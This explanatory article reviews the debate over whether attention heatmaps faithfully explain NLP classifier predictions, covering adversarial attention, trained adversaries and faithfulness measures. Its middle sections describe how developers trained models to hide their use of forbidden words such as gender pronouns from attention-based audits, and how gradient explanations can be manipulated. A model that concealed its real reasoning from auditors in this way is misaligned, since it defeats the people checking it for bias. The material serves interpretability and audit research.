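A random shuffle might miss the most different weights that keep the prediction, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them directly. They call the result adversarial attention. The search needs a measure of how different two attention distributions are, for which they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each distribution with their average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL):

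$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\left[\alpha_1 \,\Big\|\, \frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}{2}\right] + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\left[\alpha_2 \,\Big\|\, \frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}{2}\right]$$

The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when the two distributions put their weight on entirely different words. The weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same entropy, but the JSD between them is 0.37.

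For each text, the search looks for *k* alternative distributions at once. It maximises their divergence from the original weights $\hat{\alpha}$ and, to a lesser degree, from each other:

$$\max \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat{\alpha}] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}[\hat{y}^{(i)}, \hat{y}] \le \varepsilon$$

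The limit ε is 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers. The optimiser enforces the limit through a heavy penalty, so distributions can exceed it. Jain and Wallace discard those that do and report the largest JSD among the rest.

Jain and Wallace report the results as histograms, without an overall success rate. For many texts, the largest JSD was near 0.69, meaning the alternative attended to almost entirely different words. They describe finding such alternatives as "very often possible". Alternatives were somewhat harder to find when the original attention was concentrated on one word, but the trend was weak. Every dataset had texts where strongly peaked attention could be moved to other words with almost no effect on the model's output.

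The limit is much looser for confident predictions, because a two-class classifier turns a score into a probability with an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near 0 and 1. If the original probability is 0.01, any alternative with a score below about −3.9 gives a probability under 0.02 and passes. If the original probability is 0.5, the score has to stay between about −0.04 and 0.04. Some of the search's success may therefore come from confident predictions.

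### "Waste" and "was"

Jain and Wallace's main example is a hostile film review. The reviewer wonders after 15 minutes whether to leave or keep watching "to see if there was anything worth", and concludes "what a waste of time". The BiLSTM gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its heatmap highlights "waste". The search finds another attention distribution that highlights "was" and gives the same probability. Shuffling the attention weights changes the prediction by a median of 0.006, and the correlation between attention and gradients is 0.29.

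A simplified version with three hidden states and made-up numbers illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that the states at "waste", "was" and "movie" would give scores of −6, −5 and −1 if each held all the weight:

| | Weight on "waste" | Weight on "was" | Weight on "movie" | Score | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −5.40 | 0.004 |
| Alternative | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | −4.65 | 0.009 |

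The two distributions have a JSD of 0.37, but the probabilities differ by only 0.005, which is within the limit.

The hidden state at "was" can be negative even though the word isn't, because one half of the BiLSTM reads from the end of the text and has already read "waste of time" when it reaches "was". Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. But if the hidden state at "was" carries information from "waste", both sets of weights could draw on the same word. This would still support their warning about heatmaps, since a reader who saw "was" highlighted would be misled about which word mattered.

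### Exceptions

Attention behaved more like an explanation when the classifier recognised diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. For patients the model identified as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only alternative weights close to the original ones. For patients without the diagnosis, very different weights gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are highly reliable signs of diabetes, so the predicted probability of diabetes falls if attention moves away from them. No single word signals that a patient does not have diabetes, so where attention goes in those summaries may matter little.

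The rank correlations do not reflect this difference. The correlation between attention and gradients is 0.38 in the diabetic class and 0.47 in the other. Whether attention picks out the few words that determine the prediction hardly affects a rank correlation over nearly 2,000 words.

Jain and Wallace also report better agreement on tweets about drug reactions, where a few words are again enough to identify the correct label. They call such cases exceptions to the rule, but these cases suggest that attention may be informative when the evidence is confined to a few words and the classifier needs them.

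### From the results to the conclusion

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A heatmap of attention weights is a faithful explanation only if the highlighted words are responsible for the prediction.
2. If they are, attention should rank words in roughly the same way as measures of how much each word affects the prediction.
3. If they are, moving attention to very different words should change the prediction.
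4. In recurrent classifiers, attention agrees only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores.
5. In the same classifiers, very different attention often leaves the prediction almost unchanged.
6. Therefore, attention heatmaps from these classifiers do not reliably show why a prediction was made.

Jain and Wallace conclude in their abstract that standard attention modules "do not provide meaningful explanations". In their discussion, they more cautiously call the ability of attention to explain predictions "at best, questionable", especially with a complex encoder, and the evidence supports this more cautious claim.

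Requiring different attention to change the prediction assumes that a prediction has only one good explanation. One of the artificial stories reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. Weight on either mention of "garden" could produce the right answer. Jain and Wallace accept that there may be several plausible explanations and think a model should then highlight all of them, though they acknowledge that others might accept one that is sufficient. Measures of faithfulness also differ on this point. Sarpong and Commey describe one that removes the top-ranked words and records how far the prediction falls, and another that keeps only those words. If two words each justify the prediction on their own, an explanation that names only one of them passes the second test but fails the first.

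Jain and Wallace also concede that the classifier's attention layer might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter build on this point in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They object that the search detaches the weights from the model that computes them and runs separately for every text. The search shows that the output layer would give nearly the same prediction with other weights, but not that any model normally uses those weights.

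*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) says the results establish that several attention patterns can implement the same computation. This claim is stronger than the experiment supports, because Jain and Wallace found only that different attention weights can give nearly the same prediction from the same hidden states. The vectors that reach the output layer may still differ considerably.

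In their later talk, Jain and Wiegreffe said the original work assumed that any explanation must be faithful, but didn't make this assumption clear enough. Jain by then accepted that several valid causes can exist, but still questioned whether attention can reveal which one the model used. Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, depending on the dataset and the model.

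### Are gradients and leave-one-out scores a fair yardstick?

A weak correlation between attention and another measure of importance counts against attention as an explanation only if the other measure is a good one. Jain and Wallace say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective, but they still find it worrying that attention agrees poorly with both.

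Gradients can be a poor measure of how much an input contributed to the output. Bastings and Filippova call this contribution saliency and distinguish it from sensitivity, which is how much a change in the input would change the output. If a model's score is 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, the gradient is larger for *a*, but the whole score comes from *b*. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 and 2, which matches the contributions. Jain and Wallace's version already does this, because they take the gradient only for the vocabulary entry of the word that is present. That entry's input value is 1, so the result equals the gradient multiplied by the word's vector. A problem remains because a gradient describes tiny changes, whereas a word is either in a text or not.

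The choice to hold attention fixed also affects the gradient scores. Jain and Wallace defend it as the natural match for a heatmap, because the gradient then measures how much a word matters given the attention it received. Leave-one-out scores don't require this choice, since the classifier recalculates its attention after each deletion.

But leave-one-out scores fail when words are redundant. If a review contains "dreadful" twice and either one is enough to make the prediction negative, deleting one changes nothing, so both score zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, compare these scores with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. It adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each word changes the result when it is added. Each "dreadful" is added before the other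 in half the orders, so each gets half the credit. If attention gave both words a weight of 0.5, it would match the Shapley values but not the leave-one-out scores.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that, except in special cases, neither attention weights nor leave-one-out scores can be Shapley values. Deleting a word can also produce text unlike anything in the training data, as Bastings and Filippova note, so the prediction may change because the text is strange rather than because the word is missing.

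Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tested whether any measure could serve as the standard. They repeated the correlation test with a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and with DistilBERT, a small transformer. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout. They trained three copies of each model and compared attention with five newer measures of importance on 500 texts per copy. The table includes three of these: LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions on masked copies of the text; Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a blank input and the real one; and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input.

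| Measures compared (Kendall's τ) | BiLSTM, film reviews | BiLSTM, sentence pairs | DistilBERT, film reviews | DistilBERT, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
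| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

For the BiLSTM on film reviews, the results support Jain and Wallace, because the other measures agree with one another much more than with attention. On sentence pairs, attention agrees with the other measures about as well as they agree with each other. In DistilBERT, all the correlations are low, and some of the highest involve attention.

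Methods with the same theoretical basis can also give different results. Neely and colleagues also used two approximations to Shapley values, which had correlations of 0.04 to 0.18 with each other in DistilBERT. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had proved that attention flow is a Shapley value within a layer, but in *Order in the Court* (2021) its correlations with the same two approximations were only 0.02 to 0.23. This is less surprising given that attention flow divides up the total flow of attention rather than the model's prediction.

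Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other measures. In one of their examples, nearly every method highlights the word "technically", but the average correlation between the methods' rankings is 0.01. They recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition. That would test whether an explanation is plausible, which is not what Jain and Wallace wanted to know.

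## Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply and models trained to attend differently

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter call Jain and Wallace's work on the weak rank correlations convincing. They object instead to the search for very different attention weights that leave a prediction almost unchanged. They first made the argument in a blog post. Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the online discussion that followed, and the published reply addresses the revised version.

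### Two objections to the search

Training adjusts a classifier's attention layer together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace's search treated every weight as a free number, chosen separately for each text. An IMDB review has 179 tokens on average, and a two-class prediction depends on a single score. Keeping that score and the sum of the weights fixed leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can vary, so Wiegreffe and Pinter are not surprised that the search succeeded. They argue that a real alternative to the original heatmap would have to come from a trained model that computes its weights itself for every text.

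Results from question answering fit Wiegreffe and Pinter's suspicion that two-class tasks made the search for alternative weights easy. Shuffling the weights changed answers to questions about CNN articles much more than it changed most two-class predictions. In Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the alternative weights also tended to concentrate on another word of the same type as the answer.

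Their other objection would hold even if a real model did produce the alternative weights. People use attention as "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding a second one does not make the first one false. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that Jain and Wallace's demand makes sense if a heatmap is supposed to show which words were responsible for a prediction, because a model that could produce very different weights for the same prediction would then be a real problem. They therefore looked for such a model, after running three simpler tests.

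### Classifiers that hardly need attention

All four tests use a BiLSTM with one attention layer, like Jain and Wallace's, on two-class tasks from their study. The simplest test replaces the learned weights with equal weights for every token and retrains the classifier. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of positive texts it finds.

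| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnoses | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News (world or business news) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

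Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention "is not explanation if you don't need it" and drop the two news datasets from their other tests. They keep the film-review sentences as a borderline case, although uniform attention lowers performance there almost exactly as much as on 20 Newsgroups, one of the datasets they drop.

Setting these datasets aside weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence against attention in general, but it does not make heatmaps of the news classifiers more reliable as explanations. A heatmap of an AG News classifier would still highlight certain words, and a reader would not be able to tell from it that the classifier could do without those attention weights.

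The test also shows that attention spread can vary without a change in context reliance. Uniform attention has the widest possible spread, and any learned attention is narrower. But both classifiers receive only the review as input, so both rely on it for everything they get right.

### Eight copies of the same classifier

Judging whether an alternative heatmap is extreme requires knowing how much heatmaps differ between ordinary models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of each classifier with different seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random starting parameters. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) to measure how far each copy's attention was from the original's.

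For sentences from film reviews, the copies attended much like the original. For patients without diabetes, the copies' attention already differed so much that Wiegreffe and Pinter call the divergent weights found by Jain and Wallace's search less impressive. No particular word signals that class, so training is unlikely to settle on the same one each time.

The diabetes result can support either side. It makes the search's success less remarkable, but it also means that a hospital that trained a different copy of the model would have got a different heatmap for the same patient, often with the same diagnosis. Whether that discredits the heatmaps depends on whether the copies reach their diagnoses in the same way.

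### Attention weights as guides for a simpler model

If learned attention weights pick out informative words, they should help a model that did not produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with a small network much like Jain and Wallace's averaging model, which processes each word separately. They gave it fixed weights for each text during training and testing. The weights came from four sources, including a classifier they had trained to attend differently, described below.

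| Source of the weights (F1) | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences from film reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, although the gain on single sentences was tiny. It matched the full BiLSTM on IMDB when using the BiLSTM's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the weights encode some measure of a word's importance that does not depend on the model.

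Part of the gain could come from information about context that the simple model cannot compute itself. The BiLSTM computes its weights after processing the whole text, so the weights can carry that information. In "not good", for instance, a BiLSTM that has processed both words might shift its weight to "not". The simple model would then benefit from how the BiLSTM processed the phrase, as well as from which words it weighted most.

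Weights from the BiLSTM trained to attend differently were mostly poor guides, and on film reviews they were worse than uniform weights. The exception was anaemia, where Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest the adversary's attention stayed closer to the original because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter take these failures as evidence that the alternative weights are not equally good explanations. But the test measures whether weights are useful to another model, not whether they reveal what the original model used. In Jain and Wallace's film review, a weight on "was" could be useful to the BiLSTM, whose hidden state there may reflect "waste", but useless to a model that sees only the word itself. The test does show that ordinary BiLSTMs in these tasks tend to put their weight on words that are informative by themselves, which Jain and Wallace's experiments had left open.

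### Training a model to attend elsewhere

The fourth test meets the demand that Wiegreffe and Pinter made of Jain and Wallace. They trained a new BiLSTM, the adversary, to give the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. For each text, training minimises

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where *a* stands for the adversary and *b* for the original, or base, model. The total variation distance (TVD) penalises different predictions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) rewards different attention, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Unlike the earlier search, one set of parameters has to work for every text.

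Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in predictions against the change in attention for many values of λ. A curve that stays flat for a long way before rising means attention can change a lot with little effect on predictions, which supports Jain and Wallace. If the curve rises steeply at once, even small changes in attention change the predictions substantially. The table gives two points on each curve. The JSD cannot exceed 0.693.

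| Dataset | λ | Change in attention (JSD) | Change in predictions (TVD) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
| Anaemia | 0.0005 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.942 |
| Anaemia | 0.001 | 0.576 | 0.030 | 0.938 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.000525 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.823 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.001 | 0.623 | 0.038 | 0.815 |
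| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| IMDB | 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |

On IMDB, the adversary moved most of its attention to other words and lost no accuracy. On Diabetes, a similar shift lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. For patients who did have diabetes, the curve came close to the steep shape that supports attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace had also found an exception for these patients.

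Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of the curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They also say that the earlier search considerably exaggerated the effect, because it found weights that differed more from the original, and changed the predictions less, than any of their trained adversaries could. In one film review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the search moved all the weight to an arbitrary word, while the adversary kept the weights of several words above 0.1.

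Some of that gap comes from retraining itself. With λ set to 0, the new model is trained only to imitate the original's predictions, yet its predictions still differ by an average TVD of 0.008 to 0.032. Jain and Wallace's search kept the original hidden states and only had to keep predictions within a TVD of 0.01 on each text, which gave it an advantage unrelated to attention.

The same runs contain some evidence in favour of attention. With λ at 0, training did not reward the new model for attending like the original or unlike it, yet the JSD was between 0.043 and 0.098. At least on these four tasks, a model that learns to make the same predictions tends to end up with similar attention weights unless it is trained to attend differently.

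The KL term pushes in a particular direction. Written out, it equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) = -\sum_i \alpha_{a,i} \ln \alpha_{b,i} - H(\alpha_a)$$

where $H(\alpha_a)$ is the entropy of the adversary's own weights. Lower entropy therefore raises the reward directly, and the reward is largest when all the weight sits on the single token that the original model attended to least. If the original gave that token 0.001, the KL is 6.9. So the adversary's training favours narrow attention as well as different attention, and the narrowness is no sign of how many words the classifier needs.

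Wiegreffe and Pinter reach a mixed verdict. Adversaries exist for LSTM classifiers on some tasks, as Jain and Wallace had supposed, so researchers should be cautious about treating attention as the only true explanation of a prediction. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a plain-language account of the work, warns against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and recommends running the tests on each model and task separately.

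### Training a model to hide what it uses

An auditor may care more about whether heatmaps can conceal something than whether they can differ. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to keep their attention off chosen words while still using them. They changed the training itself because they agreed with Wiegreffe and Pinter that weights no model produces would never mislead anyone.

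Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal{L}$. If *I* is the set of forbidden words in a text, the model minimises

$$\mathcal{L} - \lambda \ln\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big)$$

The sum inside the logarithm is the share of attention on the forbidden words. The penalty is 0.01λ when this share is 1%, 0.69λ at 50%, and 4.6λ at 99%. For a transformer, the penalty can apply to the average over heads or, in case an auditor checks the heads one by one, to the head that attends most to the forbidden words.

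The experiment needs tasks in which the forbidden words clearly help, so that high accuracy proves the model is using them. Pruthi and colleagues chose four:

- Deciding whether a biography describes a surgeon or another kind of physician. Words such as "she" and "Mr" are forbidden. Over 80% of the surgeons were men, and the researchers kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians to make gender more useful still.
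- Labelling Wikipedia biographies as male or female, where the labels come from the pronouns and the pronouns are forbidden.
- Judging the sentiment of a film review with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence attached. The whole review is forbidden.
- Predicting from a reference letter whether a student got into graduate school. The student's rank and percentile are forbidden.

The table gives accuracy and the share of attention on the forbidden words, in percent. The left column gives accuracy for a model that never sees those words. The manipulated models use λ = 1. For BERT, the attention shares are averaged over heads.

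| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, normal training | Attention on the words | Accuracy, manipulated | Attention on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | under 0.01 |
| Surgeon or physician, BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | under 0.001 |
| Male or female, BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.000001 |
| Review plus distractor, BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 0.07 |
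| Review plus distractor, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.6 | under 0.001 |
| Reference letters, BiLSTM | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 74.2 | under 0.01 |
| Reference letters, BERT | 68.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 | 75.2 | under 0.01 |

Most of the models ended up with no visible attention on the forbidden words but kept almost all of their accuracy. The clearest case is the pronoun task, where a BiLSTM reaches 63.3% accuracy without the pronouns, while the manipulated BiLSTM reaches 100% with practically no attention on them. A measure of attention spread or share computed from the manipulated model's weights would wrongly suggest that the pronouns play no part.

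The BiLSTM had more trouble with the film reviews, which Pruthi and colleagues attributed to the model being too small. On the reference letters, the manipulated BiLSTM was no more accurate than a BiLSTM that never saw the ranks, so in this one case its low attention to the ranks probably did mean that it had stopped using them.

### How the information gets through

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways models can still use forbidden words while avoiding the penalty. In a BiLSTM, the recurrent connections carry information from a forbidden word into the hidden states of its neighbours before attention is applied. To confirm this, they set the attention on every pronoun to exactly zero in the manipulated BiLSTM for the pronoun task. The model still labelled over 99% of the biographies correctly.

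A simpler model, which applies attention directly to the word vectors, cannot carry the pronouns' information to other positions. When they zeroed the pronouns' weights in this model, accuracy fell to about 50%. During training, the model had instead lengthened the pronouns' vectors to make up for their small weights. Its attention on pronouns had dropped from 99.2% to 0.8%, so a pronoun's vector would have to be 124 times as long to contribute as much as before. Contribution norms would reveal this model's reliance on pronouns but not the BiLSTM's, because the BiLSTM vectors that carry the pronoun's information are at other positions.

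Pruthi and colleagues also trained models that produce a sequence to avoid attending to the input word that corresponds to each output word. A model that reverses a list of symbols kept 99.8% accuracy while its attention on the corresponding symbol fell from 94.1% to 0.01%. Among manipulated models that differed only in their random seed, some attended one or two positions away from that symbol, and others put all their attention on the first hidden state.

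In English-to-German translation, attention was harder to manipulate without lowering translation quality. The normal model put 20.6% of its attention on the matching English words and scored 24.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. A model trained to put only 1.1% there scored 20.6, still above the 18.5 of a model with uniform attention. Attention seems to be harder to manipulate when the model depends on it more, much as with diabetes in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments.

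### What readers concluded from the heatmaps

To test whether the manipulation would fool people, Pruthi and colleagues showed heatmaps from BiLSTMs for the surgeon task to three graduate students who did not know about the project. For each of three kinds of attention, each student looked at 50 biographies and said whether gender had influenced the prediction. After each set, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the model.

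| Attention shown | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' manipulation | 0% | 2.67 |

All three models were about 96% accurate, which they could reach only by using gender. The students trusted the manipulated heatmaps nearly as much as the normal ones, because the manipulated ones still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine". Wiegreffe and Pinter's method usually put all the weight on one uninformative word, as its KL term encourages, and the students noticed that something was wrong.

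Three readers is a small sample, even though they agreed almost perfectly. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) ran a larger experiment with 200 participants and found that altered explanations from a different technique, GradCAM, also fooled people. They also trained software that detected small alterations with over 80% accuracy, but only with enough domain knowledge.

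### From trained adversaries to ordinary models

Because developers can manipulate attention, a heatmap cannot show that a model ignores gender when the developer had a reason to hide its use. An auditor who sees 0.01% of the attention on "she" learns very little without knowing how the developer trained the model.

These results do not show that ordinary training produces misleading weights. In the same experiments, the normally trained BiLSTM put 50.3% of its attention on gender words in the surgeon task, although they made up only 6.5% of the text, and 96.8% on pronouns in the other biography task. Without a penalty, the weights showed the model's reliance on gendered words. They become misleading when the loss function penalizes attention to those words, and anyone who could inspect the training code would see that penalty.

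Gradient-based explanations can be manipulated too. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, merged a BERT classifier with a small second network that had hardly any effect on predictions but produced huge gradients at words of their choosing. On a similar surgeon task, the first word of the biography had the highest gradient score in 5.75% of texts before the merger and 97.4% after it, while accuracy fell from 95.85% to 95.53%. Integrated Gradients was mostly unaffected, though a further round of training on a sentiment task made it misleading about half the time. If being open to manipulation disqualified a method, it would also disqualify the gradients that Jain and Wallace used as a yardstick.

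Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary hides nothing in particular, but it makes the same predictions as the original model with different attention. Concluding from this that attention does not explain the original either assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. If that were true, a faithful method would have to give both models the same explanation, so attention would not be faithful.

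Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption as one that researchers use, without endorsing it. Pruthi and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt it. Their manipulated models predicted as well as the normal ones but relied on longer word vectors or neighbouring hidden states, so accurate explanations of the two should differ. A trained adversary is therefore weak evidence against the original model's heatmap. The manipulated heatmaps are stronger evidence against attention as an explanation because they need no comparison between models. The manipulated model uses the pronouns, but its attention weights do not show this.

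### Different attention without an adversary

One can train the same model repeatedly to check whether ordinary training also leads to very different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this with BiLSTMs, and later work has done it with transformers.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer to complete strings of nested brackets, such as "[()]". The models were at least 97% accurate, but most of them did not focus attention on the last bracket still open, which is what a person would keep track of. Across 40 seeds, the attention patterns for one string differed by an average of 2.20, measured as a sum of squared differences between weights, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. Wen and colleagues also proved that uniform attention can solve the task, and models they trained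 with uniform attention were over 99% accurate.

Training did not reward these models for attending differently. The result is closer to Jain and Wallace's original claim than any of the adversaries' results, though it comes from a toy task and tiny models. When Wen and colleagues restricted the first layer to passing on only each bracket's type and depth, the variation fell by more than half, to 0.24. They think this restriction leaves fewer solutions for training to find.

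The results are less extreme in language models. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style models with 2 to 12 layers, up to 50 times each with different seeds. They matched every head to the most similar head in the same layer of another copy and scored the match by the cosine similarity of the two heads' attention weights. In a model with eight layers, the score was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth, and it fell further for longer texts. These scores probably overstate how similar the heads are, because the method always picks the best match and a sink shared by both heads would raise the score. The vectors that the layers pass on were much more similar across copies than the heads were.

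Heads whose attention varies between copies also contribute to performance. The deeper the least stable heads were, the more they mattered to performance relative to others in their layer. A change to the training algorithm that keeps parameters from growing large made heads in the deeper models considerably more consistent across copies, with almost no loss in performance.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps in every copy of a model, but at different locations in the network. A claim that a model contains such a head would therefore carry over to another copy, but a heatmap of layer 3, head 5 would not.

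One trained copy's attention can still accurately describe that copy, but a heatmap from a single training run is weak evidence of how the task has to be done. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the matter as contested.

By 2020 the two sides had found some common ground, and all four researchers wrote *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* together (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020). They call it misleading to present attention as a heatmap over the input words, because each weight applies to a mixture of them. Their method, FRESH, can still use attention, but only to choose a passage. A first classifier scores the words, by attention or by gradients, and the highest-scoring 10% to 30% of the text becomes the passage. A second classifier then trains and predicts on the passages alone.

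The second classifier received only the passage, so the passage faithfully explains its prediction whether or not the attention scores were meaningful. The passage does not explain the first classifier or show which of its words mattered.

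## What an explanation of a model has to do

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights show why a model made a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. The two teams also disagreed about experiments, but much of the dispute comes from their different uses of the word "explanation".

### Three meanings of "explanation"

In the least demanding sense, an explanation makes one part of the model transparent, meaning that people can understand what that part does. Attention weights are explanations in this sense because they show how the attention layer combined its inputs, whatever the rest of the model did with the result.

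An explanation can also be a plausible rationale. People often justify a past action with a story that may not describe what happened in their brains, and a model's explanation could do the same. Under this definition, Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights don't count against attention as an explanation, because several stories can justify one decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that only people can judge whether a rationale is plausible, and Jain and Wallace did not ask people to judge.

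In the strictest sense, an explanation is a faithful account of what produced the output, which is what Jain and Wallace were looking for. Under this definition, getting the same prediction from very different attention weights does count against attention as an explanation.

| What the explanation has to do | How to test it | Verdict on attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Make one part of the model understandable | Inspect that part | They qualify |
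| Give people a convincing reason | Ask people | They often qualify |
| Identify what produced the output | Change the input or the model | It depends on the model and the task |

Some philosophers of science would rule out attention as an explanation. The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that attention weights alone cannot be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate the link between attention and the output from the rest of the network. This seems too strict. Testing a cause means changing it while holding fixed whatever does not depend on it. Jain and Wallace did this when they shuffled the weights and kept the hidden states the same. Later parts of the network also change, but those changes are part of the effect being tested.

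### Why plausibility cannot stand in for faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing the two properties is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about how the model reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

Testing whether an explanation helps people make better decisions does not show whether it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when its heatmap looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

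They also advise against asking people to judge faithfulness, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Comparing heatmaps with words that people have marked as important has a similar flaw, because the words the model ought to use may not be the ones it does use. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive because it ignores "not" in "not good". A faithful heatmap would highlight "good" but not "not", so it would score badly against the words people marked.

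### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Researchers have usually tried to show that an explanation method is unfaithful by finding a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg think this will nearly always succeed, because an explanation leaves out some of what the model does and so will be wrong for some inputs. They propose asking instead whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. For example, the diabetes classifier's attention weights were hard to replace without changing its prediction, but only for patients with the disease. Its heatmaps may therefore deserve more trust for those patients.

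Jacovi and Goldberg left open how to measure degrees of faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) offer one way in *ICE*. Suppose a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment, and gives 0.50 when there is no text. If attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive", and these two words alone score 0.72, they preserve 0.22 of the 0.28 that the text added, or 79%. The test then compares this figure with those for 50 random selections of the same number of words. The explanation's win rate is the share of random selections it beats, and 50% is no better than chance.

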